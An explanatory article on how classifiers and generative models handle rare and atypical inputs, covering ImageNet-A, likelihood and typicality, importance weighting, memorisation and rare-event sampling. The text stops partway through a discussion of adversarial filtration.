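# How generative models handle rare and atypical inputs: natural adversarial examples, likelihood and distribution shift

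## Background: natural adversarial examples and generative models

A natural adversarial example is a real, unaltered input that people handle easily and that a machine-learning model gets wrong. The term comes from research on image recognition. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021) show two unedited photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, gets wrong. It labels a fox squirrel a "sea lion" and a dragonfly a "manhole cover", both with 99% confidence. The researchers estimate that graduate students in their group named about 90% of pictures of this kind correctly.

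ResNet-50 only chooses labels. Many widely used AI systems are generative models, which write text, answer questions about pictures or make pictures from a description. Researchers have begun to ask whether these models also fail on unusual real inputs. This is harder to test in a generative model than in a network that chooses labels, partly because the two kinds of model do different things.

### Classifiers and generative models

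A classifier takes an input and picks a label from a fixed list. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Given a new photograph, the network divides 100% among the categories and returns the one with the largest share. That share is its confidence. Ideally, labels given with 60% confidence would be correct 60% of the time, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this. The list also has no "none of these" option, so a picture of something outside the 1,000 categories still gets one of the labels.

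A generative model learns what its data are like as a whole, well enough to produce more of them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the method behind many image generators, gives the standard account. A large collection of examples, such as photographs or sentences, is treated as draws from an unknown probability distribution in which some examples are common and others very rare. A neural network learns an approximation of that distribution, and sampling from the approximation generates new examples. The model can also be used to compute an existing example's likelihood, which is how probable the model makes that example.

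A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The likelihood of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives "snow" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, "is" 0.2 after "snow", and "white" 0.1 after "snow is". The likelihood of "snow is white" is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.0002. If "purple" has a probability of only 0.0001 after "snow is", then "snow is purple" is a thousand times less likely, though readers understand it just as easily.

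For images, the likelihood is usually a probability density. Brightness can vary continuously, so any exact image has a probability of zero, and the density measures how concentrated the model's probability is around that image. Densities can be used to compare images, but they are not probabilities and can exceed one. *Generative Models* (2026) classes three families as likelihood-based: autoregressive models, which include most language models; variational autoencoders, which compress an input and rebuild it; and diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models train on a lower bound of the likelihood instead of the likelihood itself. Some other models, such as generative adversarial networks (an older kind of image generator), produce samples but no usable likelihood.

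Training a likelihood-based model means raising the average log-likelihood of the training examples. Assigning zero probability to any example would incur an infinite penalty, so training pushes the model to leave some probability for all of them. But because the objective is an average, a kind of input that makes up one example in 100,000 contributes only one term in 100,000, and a model can score very well while describing that kind of input badly.

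Likelihood alone is not a safe guide to the quality of a model's samples. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) cites a 2016 finding by Theis and colleagues that a high likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to produce good-looking samples.

### What counts as an input

A classifier takes a photograph as input and makes an error when it assigns the wrong label. For generative models, what counts as an input or an error depends on the kind of model.

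| Kind of model | Input | Output | An unusual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | A prompt, in text | Text | A question about a fact that appears once in the training data |
| Vision-language model | An image and a question about it | An answer in text | A scan of two kidneys fused into one, with the question how many there are |
| Image generator | A description | An image | "A dog with five legs" |
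| Density model | The data point itself | Its likelihood | A photograph of a kind that was absent from training |

An input can be atypical in different ways. The prompt "a dog with five legs" uses common words in a common order, and only the picture it describes is strange. For a vision-language model, the image and the question may each be ordinary but difficult in combination. *NaturalBench* (2024), a test for vision-language models, therefore defines adversarial samples for these models as image-question pairs that people answer easily and models do not.

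A density model returns no answer that anyone could mark right or wrong. It makes its mistake when it gives a high likelihood to an input unlike anything in its training data, which matters to anyone who hoped to use the likelihood as an alarm. (A language model can play this part too, since it assigns a likelihood to any text.)

### Computed and natural adversarial examples

The older kind of adversarial example is calculated. Szegedy and colleagues first reported such examples in 2013, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes them as inputs formed by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" of ordinary data. In the standard illustration, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reproduces, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a slight change to the pixels, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with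 99.3% confidence, although a person cannot tell the two pictures apart.

To turn an ordinary picture into an adversarial one, the attacker works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the network's error. The attacker then changes all the pixels at once in the direction that increases the error, each by no more than a small cap. In one set of experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues set the cap at 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Stronger attacks repeat this several times, and after each round they trim any change that exceeds the cap. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the networks' vulnerability to their being nearly linear, which lets many tiny changes that push the output the same way add up to a large one.

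Researchers find natural adversarial examples by searching existing images, not by computing changes to the pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, discarded those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear images from the rest to make a test set, ImageNet-A. The images are still called "adversarial" because they were selected against a particular model. The 2019 version of the paper gives a practical reason for studying such images, taken from Gilmer and colleagues. Real attackers can often submit any input they like, so there is no reason to expect them to restrict themselves to invisible changes. An attacker could choose a photograph that the classifier already gets wrong.

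The two kinds of example also differ in what causes the error. The change that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon means nothing to a human viewer, but errors on natural photographs often have a cue that a person can point to. One classifier calls a dragonfly a banana, presumably because a yellow shovel lies nearby. Protection against one kind also does not carry over to the other. Training on computed examples barely changed accuracy on the natural photographs, and in the 2021 experiments accuracy fell slightly. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, report a similar result for newer models. They tested versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, that other researchers had hardened against computed changes. These versions did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A.

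### Rare, hard and shifted inputs

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups. A classifier trained on pictures like these faces a distribution shift when it is given photographs taken in fog or with the object half hidden, even if every object belongs to a class it was trained to recognize.

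An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or category than the training data. For example, the sun's photosphere is not among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50 labelled a picture of it "jellyfish" with 99% confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues collected such pictures in a companion test set, ImageNet-O. By contrast, a photograph of a toaster in translucent shrink wrap is a rare input within the distribution, because toasters are an ImageNet category and only the wrapping is uncommon.

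An input can be improbable, hard for a model, or drawn from a changed distribution. People easily confuse these three properties, which do not always occur together. For example, about one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused at the lower end. Scans of this condition may be rare in a model's training data but are routine in a clinic that specialises in kidney malformations. A model used there would then face a distribution shift, and the scans would be improbable only relative to its training data. Only testing can show whether the model interprets them correctly.

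ImageNet-A is a collection of images that ResNet-50 failed on, so they are hard but not necessarily rare. Its creators deliberately left out rare categories such as the snow leopard. Many of the images show unusual scenes, but the selection did not require this.

### From classifiers to generative models

Every model in the 2021 paper is an image classifier. They range from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, through many descendants of ResNet to DeiT, which uses the transformer architecture also found in language models. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each model photographs and recorded its labels and confidence. They tested no language models, vision-language models, image generators or density models. The 2019 version mentions generative models as a tool that earlier researchers had used to synthesise images that fool classifiers.

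The photographs were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and all the other classifiers largely failed on them too. This is good evidence that image classifiers shared a weakness, but little evidence about language models. According to the paper, its filtering method came from language research, where errors transferred less well between models. Examples that fooled BERT, a language model from 2018, did not reliably fool GPT-1, a weaker model.

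Other researchers had by then tested computed adversarial examples on generative models. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) reports successful attacks on variational autoencoders, in which an altered input led the model to reconstruct something surprisingly different. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) studied out-of-distribution inputs. To the team's knowledge, no earlier work had examined how robust deep generative models are to such inputs, although several groups had already found classifiers to be overconfident on them.

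Rare inputs became a stated concern for the whole field with *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper grew out of a spring 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. Manduchi and colleagues write that large generative models show some promise under distribution shift but still have difficulty capturing rare events accurately. They attribute this difficulty to the "tail" of information, which appears rarely or only once in the training data. They doubt that larger training sets alone will solve the problem and see more promise in letting a language model look things up.

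The paper by Manduchi and colleagues is a collection of expert views with no experiment of its own, so it is evidence that specialists regard rare events as a problem, but not of how large the problem is. It separates robustness to shifts in the data from adversarial robustness, by which Manduchi and colleagues mean resilience to minor variations in the input. Neither category clearly covers the fox squirrel. It fits badly under adversarial robustness because nobody varied the input, and it fits under data shift only if a single awkward photograph counts as a shift.

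Errors are harder to count in generative models than in classifiers because a generative model has an enormous space of possible outputs, and for many requests no single output is correct. Human judges disagree about which samples are better, or how closely an image matches its description. A classifier that labels a squirrel "sea lion" is wrong, but judges may disagree about a picture of a five-legged dog with one leg half hidden.

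Vision-language models avoid part of this difficulty because many questions about a picture have one right answer. The term "natural adversarial" has carried over most directly to these models, though its meaning has changed. *NaturalBench* still starts from model errors, but they are those of CLIP and a similar network, which had matched pictures with the wrong captions. ChatGPT then wrote questions about the confusing pairs, and people checked them. The models under test were not used in the selection. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, take the name from Hendrycks and colleagues and apply it to rare anatomy, such as extra fingers or mirrored organs. Across 25 vision-language models, mean accuracy was 71% on images of typical anatomy and 28% on atypical ones.

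The change of meaning affects how a score should be interpreted. If a test set contains only images that a model failed on, that model will score low by construction, and only other models' scores are informative. Mayer and colleagues define their cases by anatomy and match each with a typical counterpart, so the gap between 71% and 28% is a finding about atypical images. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions and answers about ImageNet-A photographs to test models that reply in text. Those photographs had been hard for ResNet-50, a much older network, but were not necessarily hard for the newer models. Any uncorrected errors in GPT-4o's answers would also count against the models being tested.

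To test a generative model on rare and atypical inputs, researchers first decide which inputs count as rare, then collect hard cases and detect unfamiliar ones. The tests differ for models that answer questions about images, language models and image generators. Researchers can then use the results to judge attempts to reduce the models' errors.

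## Deciding which inputs count as rare

An input is rare only relative to some collection of inputs, as the horseshoe kidney illustrates. Anyone testing a model on rare inputs must therefore choose a collection, usually the training data or the inputs the model receives in use, and a way to measure how unusual an input is within it.

### Rare, newly common and absent kinds

Suppose a vision-language model learns from a large set of abdominal scans, one in 500 of which shows a horseshoe kidney, and hospitals then use the model on patients with the same mix of conditions. Scans of horseshoe kidneys are rare but within the training distribution. The model has seen some examples, and its errors on these scans hardly affect its average score.

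If a clinic for kidney malformations adopts the same model, horseshoe kidneys become common among its inputs. Each kind of scan looks the same as before, but the proportions have changed, which is called a subpopulation shift. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) formally defines this as a shift in which only the groups' shares may differ between training and use, while inputs and correct answers within each group follow the same distribution. A group can also be a combination of features, such as an animal and its background. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because the cows in its training data stand on grass. It performs well until many of its inputs show cows on sand.

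In the third case, the training data contain no horseshoe kidneys, so the model can rely only on what it learned from other scans. Whether an input belongs to this case depends on how finely one divides the kinds of input. For example, a training set may include horseshoe kidneys and kidney tumours but no horseshoe kidney with a tumour.

### How a change in the mix changes the error

A model's average error is the mean of its errors on each group, weighted by each group's share of cases. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training data, and the model gets 50% of new cases from that group wrong and 5% of all other cases. If new cases have the same mix as the training data, the average error is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 5%, or 5.45%. If the group later makes up 40% of new cases, the average rises to 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 5%, or 23%, though the model has not changed.

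The increase equals the change in the group's share (0.39) times the gap between the two error rates (45 percentage points). *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) points out that the direction of the shift matters as well as its size. A shift towards groups the model handles well lowers the average error, and a shift between groups with equal error rates has no effect. Because an average can hide poor performance on one group, researchers often report accuracy on the worst group too, and some training methods give weak groups extra weight.

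The same calculation works without named groups if every possible case, meaning an input with its correct answer, gets a weight of its own:

error in use = average over the training distribution of (w × error on the case), where w = density in use ÷ density in training

The formula follows from multiplying and dividing by the training density, which leaves the total unchanged. In the example, w is 0.40/0.01 = 40 for the rare group and 0.60/0.99 ≈ 0.61 for everything else, and the weighted average is again 23%. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) credits this method, importance weighting, to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The errors have to come from new cases drawn from the training distribution, because a model may have memorised the answers to its training examples.

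The formula fails where the training density is zero, because the ratio would require dividing by zero and there is no training case to weight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the reweighted average is then always too low, provided that every case contributes at least some loss, because it leaves out the error from the region that training missed. If the group in the example were absent from training but made up 40% of use, reweighting would give 0.60 × 5%, or 3%. If the model failed on half of that group, the true figure would be 23%. The paper's proposed remedy needs some labelled cases from the missing region.

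A training density slightly above zero is also a problem because, as *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns, a few examples with very large weights can dominate the result. A test of 1,000 cases drawn from the training mix would contain about ten from the 1% group. Each has a weight of 40, so one more wrong answer among the ten raises the estimated error by four percentage points. For photographs and text, nobody knows the two densities. *Mandoline* (2021), which uses reweighting to evaluate models, names high-dimensional data and missing regions as the two main obstacles. The calculation is therefore most dependable when someone has already sorted the test cases into groups and knows each group's share in use.

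### Why low density does not make an input atypical

In many dimensions, low density under the training distribution is an unreliable sign that an input is atypical. A 100-dimensional standard Gaussian shows why. Each point drawn from it consists of 100 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where all the numbers are 0, and is lower by a factor of e^(r²/2) at distance r from the centre.

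If a sample consists of 100 independent standard normal numbers, its squared distance from the centre averages 100, because each number's square averages 1. Samples therefore lie near distance 10, nearly all of them between 8 and 12. The density at distance 10 is e^50 times lower than at the centre, a factor of about 5 × 10^21. Samples still land there because the space available at distance r grows in proportion to r^99, which outweighs the fall in density until r is about 10. The chance that a sample falls within distance 1 of the centre is about 2 in 10^80.

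The typical set is the region where nearly all samples from a distribution fall. A point belongs to it if its negative log-density is close to the distribution's average, so a point can lie outside the set because its density is too high. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that this also happens with deep generative models, and they base a test for unfamiliar inputs on the idea. One of their examples is a model trained on small pictures of clothing. An all-black image had the highest density of any input that researchers tried, yet they never saw the model produce one.

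Diffusion models show a similar pattern. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that targets high-density images. It produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, even for models whose training data contained no such images. Ordinary sampling does not produce these images.

Text is discrete, so it has probabilities instead of densities, but the same thing happens. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Anyone who saw that sequence would suspect it came from a different coin, because nearly all the sequences this coin produces contain around 60 heads. Each of those is less probable than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them.

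None of this captures what people usually mean by an atypical picture. A photograph of a five-legged dog on a lawn may have about the same density as one of an ordinary dog, since most of the pixels in both show grass and fur.

### Why density depends on the representation

Density also depends on how the data are written down. If squares are equally likely to have any side length up to 10 cm, their density is the same everywhere when measured by side length. When the same squares are measured by area, the density is ten times higher at a side of 1 cm than at 10 cm. Adding a millimetre to the sides of a large square increases its area more than adding a millimetre to the sides of a small one, so the same probability is spread over a wider range of areas.

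*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a reversible transformation of the data can change which points have low density. When the transformation stretches the space around a point, the density there falls by the same factor. For example, the centre of a Gaussian is its densest point, but its density becomes zero when points are described by their distance from the centre and a set of angles. Under weak assumptions, a reversible transformation can turn any distribution into a uniform one, in which every point has the same density. Other transformations can reverse the order, so that the points with the lowest density get the highest.

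Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether an input is an outlier should not depend on how the data is represented. If so, density alone cannot determine which inputs are outliers, even for a model that has learned the distribution perfectly, because density changes with the representation. Researchers therefore have to state what they assume about the representation.

The argument that density depends on how the data is represented applies to continuous data, such as images treated as lists of brightness values. Even there, the density ratio used for reweighting doesn't depend on the representation, because the factor by which a change of representation stretches the space appears in both densities and cancels. Rewriting text in a reversible code leaves its probability unchanged, but probability falls with length, so a long ordinary paragraph is less probable than a short odd sentence.

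### Measures of rarity in practice

Researchers use several stand-ins for rarity, which can give different answers for the same input.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency count | How many training examples belong to a named kind | Someone has to name the kinds and label the examples |
| Model likelihood | How probable the model makes the input | It depends on representation or length, and a high value need not mean a typical input |
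| Distance in feature space | How far the input lies from training examples, as another network represents them | It inherits that network's biases |
| Human judgement | How unusual the input looks to people | People may not know what the training data contain |

Label counts are the easiest measure of rarity to interpret, but they miss any kind of input that has no label of its own. If a dataset's only label is "bird", the counts can't show how rare owls in flight are.

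Rarity can be measured by distance in feature space, using a trained classifier to turn each image into a list of numbers, its features. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) uses three such measures. The first fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and calculates how improbable an image is under it. The second averages the distances to the image's five nearest neighbours. The third, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the space is around an image with how crowded it is around the image's neighbours.

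Sehwag and colleagues considered using a diffusion model's own likelihood estimate but decided against it. On real ImageNet photographs, the estimate correlated poorly with two common measures of how crowded an image's neighbourhood is, and it did not match human judgement. Feature distances are also flawed because classifiers, as the researchers acknowledge, rely heavily on texture and background, so removing the background alone can make a picture look rare.

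Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, scored images by how classifiers respond to them. Their five measures were:

- the smallest computed change that alters the label
- how far the model's output moves after further training on other data
- how well a group of different models agree
- how confident those models are on average
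- how much privacy protection a model can have during training and still label the image correctly (such protection limits what the model can retain about any one example)

The five scores correlated strongly on four image collections. The choices of 400 people, who made over 100,000 judgements, also tended to match the scores. People found it easier to spot odd images than good representatives. When 50 people saw the same grids of nine pictures, agreement was 80% on the worst example of a class and 27% on the best, compared with 11% by chance.

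These scores measure how hard an image is for classifiers at least as much as how rare it is. The correlations suggest that rarity and difficulty often occur together in ordinary image collections. But models confidently and correctly labelled some shirts that looked like dresses, even though they were atypical, apparently because the models had memorised them. Researchers can also ignore rarity and select images that classifiers get wrong, as was done for ImageNet-A.

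### Why a model may have to memorise rare cases

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argues that when data have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of example together make up a substantial share, a classifier has to memorise some training examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. Memorisation is usually considered a flaw in machine learning, because a model that only stores its training examples cannot generalise to new ones.

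The theory treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. Some of the rare ones will appear exactly once in the training set. If the model cannot infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it can label the example correctly only by memorising it.

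The benefit of memorising a single example depends on how common its subpopulation really is. If the subpopulation's true share is around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, similar cases will turn up in use about as often as they did in training, and memorising the example helps with all of them. If the share is far smaller, memorising it achieves almost nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish these situations, so the model has to memorise both kinds to keep the useful ones.

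Feldman turns this into a lower bound: the expected error is at least the best achievable error plus a constant, τ₁, times the expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong. The constant is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. For 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on), Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A model that did not fit them would have an error about 7 percentage points above the optimal error, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

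By the same reasoning, a model may have to memorise wrong labels, because it cannot distinguish a mislabelled picture of a rare kind from a correctly labelled one if the given label is the most plausible guess. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists two assumptions behind this argument: rare subpopulations together make up a fairly large part of the data, for instance 5–10%, and few labels are wrong.

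Feldman also gave a testable definition of memorisation. A model memorises an example to the extent that training on the example makes the model more likely to label it correctly. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated this for ImageNet by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing the networks that had seen each example with those that had not.

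About 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that including the example in training raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. That difference is modest, and the memorised set also included mislabelled images and outliers.

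More specifically, the theory predicts that particular memorised examples should help with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet. They involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on just one training example. The two images in a pair usually looked alike. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists in image classifiers, though it accounts for a small part of their accuracy.

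Labels are only part of what a generative model could memorise. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) extends the theory to information about whole examples. Sehwag and colleagues tested a diffusion model for copying by steering it towards sparse regions of feature space, generating 50,000 images and comparing them with the 1.2 million training photographs. The average distance to the nearest training photograph was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real images outside the training set. This average is weak evidence against copying, because distances would tend to be larger in a sparse region even if some images were copies. The researchers also inspected the 500 closest pairs by eye and found variations but no copies, which is more convincing.

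Memorising rare features may help a model handle combinations of them that never occurred in training. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove this for a simple linear model. If the training data have no noise, the model can recover most features that appeared only once and predict correctly when several of them occur together. In an experiment on adding three handwritten digits, the digit 9 was the rarest in training. A network that processed each digit separately could handle new combinations that included a 9, but one that processed all three as a single image did much worse. Whether a new combination counts as a kind of input absent from training therefore depends partly on how the model is built.

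### How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose one input in a million is of a certain kind, and a team tests a model on 10,000 randomly drawn inputs. The chance that the test includes even one input of that kind is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. If people then send the model a billion queries, about 1,000 will be of that kind. A model that fails on half of them will make about 500 errors of a sort its developers almost certainly never saw.

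A series of tests without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 tests without a failure rule out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

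The limit applies only to the mix of cases in the test. In the earlier example, about three of 300 cases drawn from the training mix would belong to the 1% group, far too few to bound its error. To get 300 cases from that group, a team would have to draw about 30,000 at random. For a kind of case that occurs once in a million, it would have to draw about 300 million. If the team can find such cases another way, 300 are enough to bound the error on that kind at about 1%. To work out how that error affects the average, the team would also need to know how common the kind is in use.

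### Rare outputs of language models

The same arithmetic applies to a model's outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for studying unusual outputs, with methods borrowed from statistical physics. The framework's three stages are defining the event, estimating its probability and examining examples of it.

They tried it on TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories. The prompt was always the same opening about a rhinoceros in a forest. One question was how often the model would continue with very hard-to-read text, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

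Ordinary sampling of about four million continuations produced few or no examples at the extremes, so a biased sampler was also used. It repeatedly cuts a continuation at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours extreme scores. Each text is then weighted by its probability under the ordinary model divided by its probability under the biased sampler. This is the same reweighting as for distribution shift, and it works here because the biased sampler can still produce every text that the model can.

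For about the same number of generated tokens, this method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Some of the most extreme estimates still changed considerably when Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, and they regard these estimates as probably right only to the order of magnitude. Many of the hardest texts were repetitive, including one in which a character's name turns into "ru" repeated dozens of times. The model gave such texts a high probability although nothing like them appears in its training data.

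Later in 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues) introduced a method that samples only from the original model. At intervals, it shifts sampling effort towards unfinished texts that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. The method made estimates more efficient and reliable on safety-related tasks, for both small and large models.

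Both methods are about rare outputs, which need not come from rare inputs. An ordinary prompt can produce a bizarre continuation once in a million attempts, and a very unusual prompt may produce the same wrong answer every time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* comes closer to addressing rare inputs. It starts from a precisely specified distribution of inputs and estimates how often inputs drawn from it make a small language model produce a given rare output, partly by searching for inputs that do so. No such specification exists for the photographs or questions that people will submit, so researchers who want hard natural cases have to collect them.

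## Collecting natural images that models get wrong

Adversarial filtration, the procedure behind ImageNet-A, discards the photographs that a chosen model, the filter model, classifies correctly. The method began in language research, where dataset builders use it to remove questions that a model can answer from superficial cues. Hendrycks and colleagues were the first to build image test sets this way. They filtered more strictly than builders of language datasets, who usually remove only the easiest items, and kept only images that the filter models got wrong in ImageNet-A.

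### The making of ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues began by choosing 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any confusion between two of them would be a gross error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals much more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and classes that often serve as a backdrop, such as "valley", as well as "iPod", because iPods had changed so much since 2012. The full list, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, includes the red fox, the banana, the toaster and the school bus. Because the set leaves out rare classes, it mostly tests how well a model recognises common things in unusual scenes, and a score on it is little evidence of how well the model recognises rare things.

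The candidate photographs came from the photo site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, where users upload and label pictures of wildlife. Users' labels and tags supplied the provisional classes. ImageNet's test set was too small to use, because the first round of filtering would have removed every image in some classes.

The researchers filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks. One had extra training on only the 200 classes. The other was trained on all 1,000 classes, but the researchers restricted its predictions to the 200. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph: the four corners and the centre, plus their mirror images. The researchers removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly. To exclude near misses, they also removed it if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

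Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, turned up far more often than others. To keep the errors varied, the researchers included each confusion at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then chose by hand, from this shortlist, clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. The work took several months and produced 7,500 images.

For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the models left 8,925 of them, or 11%. A cap of 15 images per wrong label reduced these to 1,452, so the shortlist must have contained at least 97 different wrong labels. The students picked 80 images, about one in a thousand of the original photographs, and could have picked hundreds more given more time.

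The filter models were right, or nearly right, on 89% of the images the team downloaded, so those 80 images are not a representative sample of dragonfly photographs. A model could fail on all 80 and still name most dragonflies correctly. Its score on ImageNet-A therefore can't be converted into an error rate for everyday use.

### How far the images depart from ImageNet

To check that the new images really come from a different distribution, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses features from Inception, an image-recognition network. The features of each collection of pictures have a mean, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. The distance between two collections is

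FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part grows as the averages move apart, and the second is zero when the two covariance matrices are the same.

ImageNet's validation and test sets are about 0.99 apart, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from either of them. This is strong evidence of a distribution shift, but it doesn't show what caused the shift. Different websites, a different mix of classes and the selection of hard images could all contribute. A large distance also doesn't mean that images are hard to classify, since clear drawings of the same objects could be just as far from ImageNet's photographs.

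The estimate that the graduate students would name about 90% of the images correctly therefore matters. Ordinary classifiers score at least that well on ImageNet's own pictures of the same 200 classes. The 90% figure is only an estimate, made by the group that built the set and knew its classes thoroughly.

### Cues that mislead classifiers

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate images and described several recurring kinds of error. Some occur because classifiers rely too much on colour and texture. For example, one network confidently mislabelled a photograph "banana", but labelled it correctly after its colours were changed.

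Background objects mislead classifiers too. Each training label applies to a whole picture, so a classifier can learn to treat whatever often surrounds an object as a sign of it. The networks associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

Some networks also apply a concept too broadly. They may label thin radiating lines "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of the spider) or mistake a digital clock for a keyboard or a calculator. Their predictions can also be unstable. Classifiers labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

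Apart from the change of colours, these are interpretations of individual pictures and of heatmaps, which mark the regions that most influenced a label. They suggest causes but don't show how many of the 7,500 errors each cause explains.

### The first scores

The 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest. They show how little most of the usual remedies helped.

| Network or training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
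|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained from scratch | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training (on computed examples) | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix, the best of the data augmentations | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs | 1.56% |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million images | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152, a larger network with redesigned blocks | 22.4% |
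| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

Data augmentation alters the training pictures to make them more varied. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one picture into another. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. It scored below 2%, which was no clear improvement, possibly because the images share no simple pattern that a network could learn from 6,000 examples.

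The original filter models score zero, or close to it, by construction. A retrained ResNet-50 took no part in the filtering, but it has the same design and training data, so the selection partly explains both its 2.17% score and any apparent advantage other designs have over it.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the errors transfer to networks that played no part in the selection. AlexNet's accuracy was 1.77%, VGG-16's 2.63% and DenseNet-121's 2.16%. If these networks' errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, they would do about as well on the filtered images as on ordinary ones, where classifiers usually reach 90%. DeiT-base, unlike the others, uses no convolutions, but it still misclassified 72% of the images. However, these shared errors do not mean that the set ranks classifiers fairly.

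Research on text shows why fairness is a separate question. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four English-language test sets with each of 18 models in turn. Their method, AFLite, uses the filter model to turn each example into a list of features. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats.

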